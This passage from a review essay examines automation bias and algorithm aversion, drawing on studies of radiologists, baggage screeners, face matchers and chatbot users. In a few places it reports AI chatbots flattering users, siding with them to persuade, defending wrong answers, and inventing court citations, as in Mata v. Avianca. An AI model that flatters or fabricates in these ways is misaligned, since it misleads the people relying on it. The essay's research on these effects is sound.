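Shaw and Nave found that people who get less enjoyment from thinking were more likely to adopt a chatbot's answers without scrutiny, which suggests that effort matters. But in another experiment they paid people for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right, and the faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong, and people who are sure of an answer don't feel that they are skipping a check.

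### Where attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give attention a central role in their explanation, finding that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for it. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who were also doing two manual tasks caught 82% of an automated system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures.

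On this account, a person who sees a system work well gradually shifts attention from it to other things. Because failures are rare, these lapses usually have no consequences, which encourages more of them. Inattention also helps to explain errors of commission. Some people look at the information that contradicts the aid but don't take it in, so an experimenter who records only whether they looked will conclude that they checked.

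Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed a cancer on 14 of the mammograms, and the readers' median detection rate on these fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On 14 others, the AI had marked something harmless. Even so, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI, compared with 21% without it.

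The radiologist Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes that eye tracking showed why readers missed cancers, which was that they looked at them less. But their eyes settled on points in the image only slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, which can hardly account for the loss of almost half the detections. They may have looked at a tumour and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. They may also have become less inclined to call any woman back in the second round, which would lower both detections and false alarms. Practice could have contributed too, since everyone read without AI first.

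An aid can also direct attention to the right places. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. With AI, they were more accurate and spent more time looking at areas that contained real lesions.

Research on airport screeners suggests that an automated aid's false alarms can cause errors even when people have little trust in the aid. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed how well 99 professional screeners detected bombs, guns and knives with an aid that marked only possible explosives. In one group, all the aid's false alarms were on harmless bags. In another, they were on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, and that group missed about eight percentage points more knives.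 Yet the screeners recognised most of the false alarms, and their average trust in the aid was only about 3 out of 7 in both groups. Perhaps screeners who have examined and dismissed a mark feel that they have dealt with the bag.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a third group saw misplaced marks on only a quarter of the bags with knives, rather than half, and did no better. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a mixture of failures is harder to adapt to. The screeners were certainly looking for bombs themselves. The aid found 75% of the bombs and they found at least 90%, so they must have caught most of the ones it missed.

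### The machine as an authority

People may also defer to a machine because they think its judgement is better than their own. In another experiment, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues traced errors of omission to lapses of vigilance. They traced errors of commission partly to the students' failure to consider other information and partly to a belief that the aid had superior judgement.

Chatbots can argue for their answers as well as state them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. The researchers assigned the adviser a right or wrong answer to defend. In the experiment that compared a language model with a human adviser, participants relied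 on the model 83% of the time and on the person 65% of the time.

Deference to machines doesn't fully explain this difference. In another experiment, some participants got only a statement of which answer the assistant considered correct, and it persuaded them much less than a conversation did. If the machine's authority were enough, the statement should have worked nearly as well. The arguments evidently mattered, but they were a poor guide to the truth. Advisers persuaded people more easily of true answers than of false ones only when participants had been very confident in their first answer.

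Participants could learn to distrust a bad chatbot if they found out the right answer after each conversation. On the last question, they followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive. Participants tended to rely on the chatbot heavily at first and less once they saw errors, so they seem to have trusted it by default.

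Wording matters too, though the evidence varies in quality:

- **Flattery.** Jones and colleagues found that flattering the participant was the strategy most associated with success. This is only a correlation, since advisers may have flattered people who were already wavering.
- **Agreement.** Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested agreeable wording directly, in experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts. People who got responses that took their side became more convinced that they were right, and trusted the AI more.
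- **Confidence.** In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim's team added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to a search engine's answers to medical questions. People agreed with the answers less and got more of the questions right.
- **Explanations.** AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations alone, then with AI, then with AI and coloured maps of the areas behind its advice. The maps could make wrong advice more persuasive, but they always came last, so the order may have affected the result.

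As described earlier, longer explanations from language models also raised readers' confidence without improving accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

### Shifting responsibility

A screener who shares a decision with an aid may feel less responsible for it. Skitka and colleagues' 2000 experiment supports this, because students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. But accountability may have worked by making them pay more attention.

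Doctors may follow automated advice that they don't believe. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up whatever the AI had marked, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk. A questionnaire about trust would not predict that they would follow the AI's advice.

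Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether such records matter. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays with supposed AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The wrong results caused fewer errors when the radiologists believed the results would be deleted than when they believed the results would stay on file. With so few readers and wrong results, this is only suggestive, but it fits what the two radiologists said.

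Trainees can also recognise that something is harmless or suspicious and still act on the AI's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which an AI gave radiology residents estimates of breast cancer risk, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. Neither inattention nor a failure to see explains these errors, because the residents' classifications were correct. The reverse, a wrong classification with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

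### Do expertise and training protect?

Experience partly protects people against false alarms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into standard risk categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table compares the results with those for false alarms in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study.

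| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Arteries rated certainly clear, no AI | The same arteries, with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced readers did best in both studies, though the aneurysm study had only three readers at each level of experience. The mammogram study had no readings without AI, so its figures compare how readers did with correct and wrong advice, but don't measure how much worse they did with wrong advice than they would have with none.

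Experience may offer less protection when an aid misses something. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study were highly experienced, yet their detection rate fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers that the AI had missed. An expert can examine a marked spot and reject it, but her knowledge doesn't help with a spot she never examines. False alarms can also mislead experts. In a 1998 simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

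The evidence on training comes partly from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

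Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If those averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three altered ones, scores on those three fell by about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained physicians who are free to ignore a chatbot can still follow its wrong advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. No group worked without AI, so part of the difference may come from the lack of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice.

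In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is therefore a little too strong. Merely being familiar with chatbots does not seem to protect people. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who were more familiar with chatbots, or trusted them more, gave fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong.

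### Outside the laboratory

The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, described earlier, was largely an error of omission, since the officers missed a failure that the ship's system barely signalled. In 2003, errors of commission contributed to two Patriot missile system accidents that killed three people in total. Horowitz and Kahn describe failures in the system's automated tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. It is hard to say whether the operators trusted the system too much, because their organisation had made following it normal.

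In the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. The reply was yes, but it was no more reliable than the original citation because it came from the same source.

The cause of the February 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, remains unresolved. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system the US military used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

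Over-reliance may also do damage that nobody notices in individual cases. Pesapane's example is computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, which American clinics adopted widely. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. He blames this partly on how radiologists read mammograms with the software, which is possible, but the software may also have been too weak to help. None of these cases shows how common over-reliance is, because people investigate accidents but seldom record the times when following a machine without checking saved time and did no harm.

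### When is it rational not to check?

Following a good aid without checking is often sensible. A check is worthwhile only if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Checking automated advice takes time and sometimes leads people to overturn good advice. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a knife and the aid misses a fifth of the knives. If the screener spends ten seconds searching each unmarked bag herself and finds half of the missed knives, she will find one in about 100,000 bags, after about 280 hours of searching. An airport might reasonably decide that this isn't worth it for a small knife, though it would decide differently for a bomb.

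The same calculation supports checking in breast screening. Suppose six women in every 1,000 have cancer, the AI misses a fifth of the cancers, and independent reading raises detection of the missed cancers from 39% to 71%, as in Taib and colleagues' study. About one more woman in every 2,600 would get a diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took 25 to 34 seconds per case with AI, depending on the number of marks. Even if independent reading added 30 seconds per case, each extra diagnosis would take about 22 hours of work, which most people would think well spent. The clinic would also have to count the healthy women whom independent readers called back.

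Some apparent errors of omission are reasonable inferences. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that people often blame complacency for what may be complex decision-making under uncertainty. Suppose someone reading a mammogram thinks there is a 10% chance of cancer, and the AI marks 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy cases. If the AI leaves this case unmarked, she should lower her estimate to about 3%. If she calls back only women with a chance above 5%, she should not call this woman back, even though such decisions will occasionally miss a cancer.

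Such inferences can look foolish in experiments because researchers include so many errors. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of Taib and colleagues' 60 cases, and half of the flawed group's recommendations in the physicians' trial were wrong, so people who expected the accuracy of a normal product were bound to do badly. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. If people used it in the same way whatever its accuracy, it would improve their results overall as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. In the aneurysm study, half of the scans contained a false alarm, but the AI still reduced the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds and raised the share of aneurysms detected from 88% to 97%, with no overall loss in specificity.

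This defence doesn't cover people who could easily have checked the advice. Skitka's students could have glanced at a reliable gauge, and the lawyers in New York could have looked up the decisions in a legal database. The defence is also weaker when an error would harm someone other than the person who saves the effort, as with the screener, who gets through her queue faster but puts passengers at risk.

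Someone who never checks also won't notice if the aid gets worse. A lawyer who looks up one citation in ten will soon discover that a chatbot invents many of them. The screener can't learn this way. If she searched one unmarked bag in 50, she would expect to find one missed knife in about five million bags.

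## Why do people reject automated advice that is right?

People also reject advice that is right, often because they have seen the system make a mistake. A mistake is a reason to trust a system less, but only slightly less if it has a long record, and many people react more strongly than that. For example, a screener who has seen an automated aid judge 90 of 100 bags correctly should lower her estimate of its accuracy from 90% to about 89% if it gets the next one wrong.

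Without feedback, people may also think the system made mistakes when it didn't. In the earlier worked example, the screener's first answer differed from the aid's on 41 of 100 bags, and the aid was right on 28 of those. If she assumes she was right every time, she will think the aid got only 59 bags right, when it actually got 80 right.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in the early 2000s that many people hold a perfect automation schema, the belief that automation works almost perfectly or not at all. Someone with this belief treats a colleague's mistake as a lapse but a machine's mistake as a sign that the machine is broken. In experiments the team published in 2003, students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even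 a reliable aid unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

People's expectations of accuracy can be far too high. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, one of which had 1,036 participants and used a statistical model to predict how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got two.

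But disappointment doesn't fully explain why people turned the model down. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts gave estimates about half as high, expecting the model to be exactly right for 16 states and themselves for nine. Many bet on their own forecast even though they expected the model to do better.

The schema also combines high expectations with all-or-nothing thinking, although the two may be distinct. In 2015 Merritt and colleagues published a questionnaire that measured them separately, and found them only weakly related. All-or-nothing thinkers lost more trust after an aid's errors, but people with high expectations did not. The effect of high expectations is unsettled, however, because Pop and colleagues found that people who expected more of automation reacted more when its reliability fell.

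### Errors that look easy to avoid

Automation loses more trust by failing at tasks people find easy than at tasks they find hard, according to research cited in Candrian and Scherer's *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* (2023). In four newer experiments, reported in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman compared blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise can recognise, with mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. Blatant mistakes put people off a predictive model and a large language model more than the subtler ones did. They had much the same effect when another person made them, so this reaction is not limited to machines.

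Rejecting a system's advice after it makes an obvious mistake is partly reasonable. If a colleague missed a gun lying in plain view, a security screener would rightly doubt that the colleague could find a hidden one. The same inference is riskier with software, which may miss an obvious gun because of some quirk in the image and still find hidden ones that no person would. But in face recognition, at least, people and machines tend to make mistakes on the same pairs of faces, so an obvious error can be a real warning.

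### False alarms

A screener sees few of the aid's misses but nearly all of its false alarms. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a knife, and the aid marks 80% of bags with knives and 2% of bags without. It will mark about 250 harmless bags for every knife it finds. The marks are still informative, because a marked bag is about 40 times as likely as the average bag to contain a knife. But in the screener's own experience, nearly every search of a marked bag finds only something harmless, such as a hairbrush.

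Designers often accept false alarms because a missed threat usually does more harm than a needless check. But after many false alarms, people may respond to alarms more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) cites several experiments that found this effect.

The effect doesn't always appear in real workplaces. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of possible collisions, and found that 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but Wickens's team found no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly. The controllers could watch the aircraft themselves and often acted before the alert. A baggage screener can see inside a bag only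 through the same image that the aid has examined, so she may be more vulnerable to the effect.

People can also underuse an aid that seldom gives false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from good ones with an alarm system that was right either 90% or 70% of the time, and the students' own accuracy was meant to fall between the two. Without feedback, students relied too little on the better system, but they also followed the worse one when they should have worked alone. Their reliance was related to their trust in the system but not to their confidence in their own judgement, which counts against simple overconfidence as the explanation. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students saw the system as a teammate and felt that both should contribute, because nobody had told them who was responsible for the decision.

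### When a confident system is wrong

An error may damage trust more if the system had seemed sure. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so participants had only the stated confidence to go on.

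For one group, the AI's stated confidence was a good guide throughout. For another, the AI's 11th to 15th answers were wrong, although its stated confidence was between 70% and 100%. That group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and its bets stayed lower through the last 45 questions, when the stated confidence was a good guide again.

In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors. People who saw five had almost recovered their ability to judge the answers by the last 20 questions, when they made the right decision 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who saw none. Yet they bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8. Someone who is right 90% of the time, and wins or loses the same amount, would earn most on average by betting the full 10 cents. These participants therefore earned less by staying cautious when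 they no longer had good reason to.

A single confident error lowered bets by only about half a cent, which was not statistically significant, so one mistake need not ruin trust, though a run of them can. Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia, but by less than they lowered bets on mathematics. The sessions lasted about seven minutes on average, which is too short to test whether trust would have recovered over days or weeks.

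### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to choose human forecasters over better algorithms. They tested one cause, seeing the algorithm err. Their participants forecast either the airline rankings or the success of business students. Before choosing whose forecasts would determine their bonus, participants saw how the model had performed, how a human had performed, both, or neither. The model did better than people in all five studies, and 83% of those who saw both performances saw it do better. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Seeing a human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

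Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which seems to conflict with evidence that people reject automated advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds and then guessed again. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The preference also appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

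The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also tended to prefer the model, or had no clear preference, until they saw its results. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, so readers can compare the effect of seeing errors with the effect of what participants could choose instead of the algorithm.

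| Choice in the airline task | Had people seen the model's errors? | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model or another participant (Logg and colleagues) | No | 88% |
| Model or oneself (Logg and colleagues) | No | 66% |
| Model or oneself (Dietvorst and colleagues)* | No | 63% |
| Model or oneself (Dietvorst and colleagues)* | Yes | 55% |

*Only people who thought the model likelier than themselves to make a perfect forecast.

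In this task, whether the alternative was oneself or a stranger made more difference (22 percentage points) than whether people had seen errors (8 points). Seeing errors had a larger effect in the business student task, where the model's forecasts were much less accurate. People who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own judgement, which people can have without any stated or implicit dislike of machines.

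Expertise strengthens that attachment. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The comparison covers only three forecasts, but it suggests that a veteran screener may be harder to persuade than a new one, even when the aid is right.

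People can appreciate an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, an algorithm combined the guesses of 314 people, so participants would have done best to adopt its answer outright. Instead, they moved their own guesses only 34% of the way toward it.

The type of task also matters. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu and colleagues tried to reconcile the two papers. It covered 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by about half a standard deviation. Searching luggage needs no personal treatment, so this result suggests that screeners will favour an aid they consider more capable than humans.

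Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that found no aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions.

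People may react harshly to an algorithm's errors partly because they prefer whatever method is normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described a test in which either a college admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 students who would fail to graduate. When officers usually made the decision, people rated the algorithm's errors 0.78 points worse than the officer's on a six-point scale. When algorithms usually made it, the difference was 0.31 points. But the usual method had also been in use for ten years and held 85% of the market, which people could reasonably take as evidence that it worked.

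People may also assume that a machine will repeat its mistakes. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithms partly because they thought algorithms, unlike humans, could not learn from errors. This fits Candrian and Scherer's finding that people reacted less badly to a failure if the experimenters called the system "AI" rather than "algorithmic", since people expect AI to learn. The assumption is right about some systems, such as those that follow a fixed rule, which will fail in the same way until somebody changes it.

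### Teams that do worse than the machine

Rejecting correct advice matters most when the system is better than its user. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) had 160 Americans judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, much as passport officers do. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a simulated face recognition system. They knew the system was right 95% of the time, and it made two errors in its 40 pairs.

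Participants' accuracy rose from 82.2% when they worked alone to 91.3% with the aid. Before using it, 130 participants said they trusted it to help, and their median improvement was 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the 30 who did not. Improvement also correlated at .32 with participants' trust in the aid minus their confidence in themselves. Both groups still averaged less than the 95% they would have scored by copying all of the aid's answers.

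According to the published averages, participants rejected about 2.6 of the aid's 38 right answers and corrected about 1.1 of its two wrong ones, so they ended with 36.5 right answers instead of the 38 they would have had by always accepting the aid's answers. The rate of over-reliance was much higher than the rate of under-reliance (about 44% compared with 7%), but under-reliance caused more errors because the aid was so seldom wrong.

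Trust also had a drawback, because people who trusted the aid corrected an average of 1.06 of its two errors, while those who did not trust it corrected 1.33. This comparison is based on only two errors per person, and Carragher and colleagues did not assign people to trust the aid, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Participants seem to have known that they would not simply copy the aid. They predicted an average score of 81.5% with its help, and only 12 of the 160 expected to score above 95%. In fact 37 did, including 15 who got every pair right. These 37 had been somewhat more accurate than average without the aid, but participants' confidence in their ability was almost unrelated to their accuracy. An airport therefore couldn't identify the people who should override the system by asking them how confident they were.

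The pattern extends well beyond faces. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the better of the two, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better, possibly because people who are better at a task can also better tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI now outperforms people at more tasks.

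Doctors have shown the same pattern. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when they tested it alone, so some physicians may have received worse advice because they asked worse questions.

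### Why overriding costs more as systems improve

Suppose a person always overrides a system when they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, then

right answers lost per right answer gained = odds that the system is right ÷ odds that the person is right

where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If a system is right 60% of the time and a person 50%, she loses 1.5 right answers for each one she gains.

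In the face-matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues, the system was right 95% of the time and the average participant about 82%. By the formula, someone who always kept her own answer would lose about four right answers for each one gained. If the system were right 99% of the time, she would lose about 21. The ratio also rises when the person is weaker at the task. If a diagnostic system were right on 80% of hard cases and a physician on 40%, she would lose six right answers for each one gained by always keeping her own diagnosis. If both tend to fail on the same cases, the ratio is even higher.

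A sensible physician would override a diagnosis only when she had a particular doubt about it. As with the X-ray aid that was right 80% of the time, her overrides would correct as many errors as they introduced only if she rejected wrong diagnoses at four times the rate at which she rejected right ones. The ratio would have to be higher if her own alternative was sometimes wrong, which is more likely in diagnosis than in a choice between two answers.

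### When overriding is right

A person should sometimes override even a much better system, because she has information that it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. In Dietvorst's forecasting tasks, the participants had the same information as the model, so they had no such reason to override it. A screener, by contrast, may have heard a passenger explain that the odd shape in his bag is a medical device, or have noticed that he keeps looking at the exit. But people can easily persuade themselves that a case is exceptional, and the face-matching participants rejected right answers without any private information.

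People may also override automated advice because they are held responsible for the outcome. If an airport punishes a screener for a missed knife but not for a needless search, she has good reason to search a bag that worries her even when the aid hasn't flagged it, however accurate the aid is. Doctors also have reputations to protect. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. A doctor who rejects an algorithm's advice for that reason may harm her patient. But if she will have to justify a treatment to the patient or a court, it is reasonable to want evidence she can check before acting on a diagnosis she can't follow. Ordering another test is then usually a better response than substituting her own diagnosis.

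## What brings trust closer to a system's real ability?

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. A remedy that only makes people more wary, or more willing to rely on a system, replaces one kind of error with the other, and wariness causes more mistakes when the system is more accurate. The screener in the earlier example, whose aid was right on 80 of 100 bags, followed 60% of its wrong advice and rejected 20% of its right advice. A warning that cut her over-reliance to 40% would prevent four mistakes, but if it also raised her under-reliance to 25%, it would add four. With an aid that was right on 95 bags, a rise of about one percentage point in under-reliance would cancel the benefit of the same cut. A good remedy therefore reduces one error without increasing the other, and an experiment must measure both to show this.

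### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display shows the system's estimate of the chance that each verdict is right. Suppose the aid shows 95% on 60 bags and 57.5% on the other 40. If both figures are accurate, it will be right on 57 of the first set and 23 of the second, or 80 in all. A screener who judges 65% of bags correctly in either set should follow the aid on the first 60 and her own judgment on the rest, which would give her 83 right answers. If the display showed 80% on every bag, it would be just as well calibrated but wouldn't help her decide when to follow the aid.

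In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles. The confidence label fitted the advice on eight of the 20 puzzles, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and medium on the other five.

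Between people's first and final scores, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The abstract gives these point differences as percentages. Misleading labels increased both kinds of error. People were more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI seemed sure, and when it seemed unsure, they rejected right advice more often than they accepted it.

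The experiment is limited evidence about well-calibrated systems, because everyone saw a mix of accurate and misleading labels. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was accurate on eight, hardly better than chance. People seem to have followed confident advice and discounted hesitant advice, which worked only where the researchers had made the labels accurate. Everyone also did the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with accurate labels may have differed in difficulty from those with misleading ones.

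People were also poor judges of which advice had helped them. They rated confident advice 2.48 and hesitant advice 1.87 on a four-point scale of usefulness, but they rated advice with fitting labels only slightly higher than advice with misleading ones (2.21 and 2.09). A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to make its system seem confident.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, because each participant worked with only one kind of AI. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Every version of the AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In the first experiment, participants got no help judging its confidence. In the second, the researchers told them whether its confidence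 was too low, accurate or too high, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. In the table, "misuse" and "disuse" are the researchers' own measures of following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, and aren't comparable with the rates in the screener example.

| AI's confidence | Help in judging it | Noticed the mismatch | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
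| Accurate | No | Not applicable | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| Accurate | Yes | Not applicable | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Too high | No | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Too high | Yes | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
| Too low | No | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Too low | Yes | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |

Only about a quarter of people noticed without help that the AI's confidence was wrong, and about three quarters noticed with help, but their decisions hardly improved. When the AI was overconfident, people with help followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. They trusted the AI's predictions less, with an average rating of 4.4 compared with 5.2 among people without help, although the AI was no less accurate and they could have kept using its confidence scores by roughly adjusting for the exaggeration.

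Correcting an aid's confidence score works better than warning the user about it. If an aid has been right on 70% of the bags for which it showed 80%, its developer can make it show 70%, if the record comes from similar bags. People whose AI showed accurate confidence gained about 12 percentage points of accuracy. Unaided people averaged 65% on these photographs, so the aided group probably reached about 77%, better than the AI alone. But no group saw the AI's advice without a confidence score, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the score.

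Other results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved how well people's reliance matched its correctness, while written explanations made no significant difference. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people decide when to trust an AI but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Raees and Papangelis's review lists showing uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though it cites only one experiment for this. A confidence display can show the screener which of the aid's verdicts are doubtful, but it helps her only if she judges those bags better than the aid does.

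### Uncertainty in words

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, and people respond strongly to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers that began with each of many phrases. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time for "I am certain it's". The rates were 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", but all the reported rates are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. That is too few to tell whether people take "pretty sure" to be weaker than "fairly sure".

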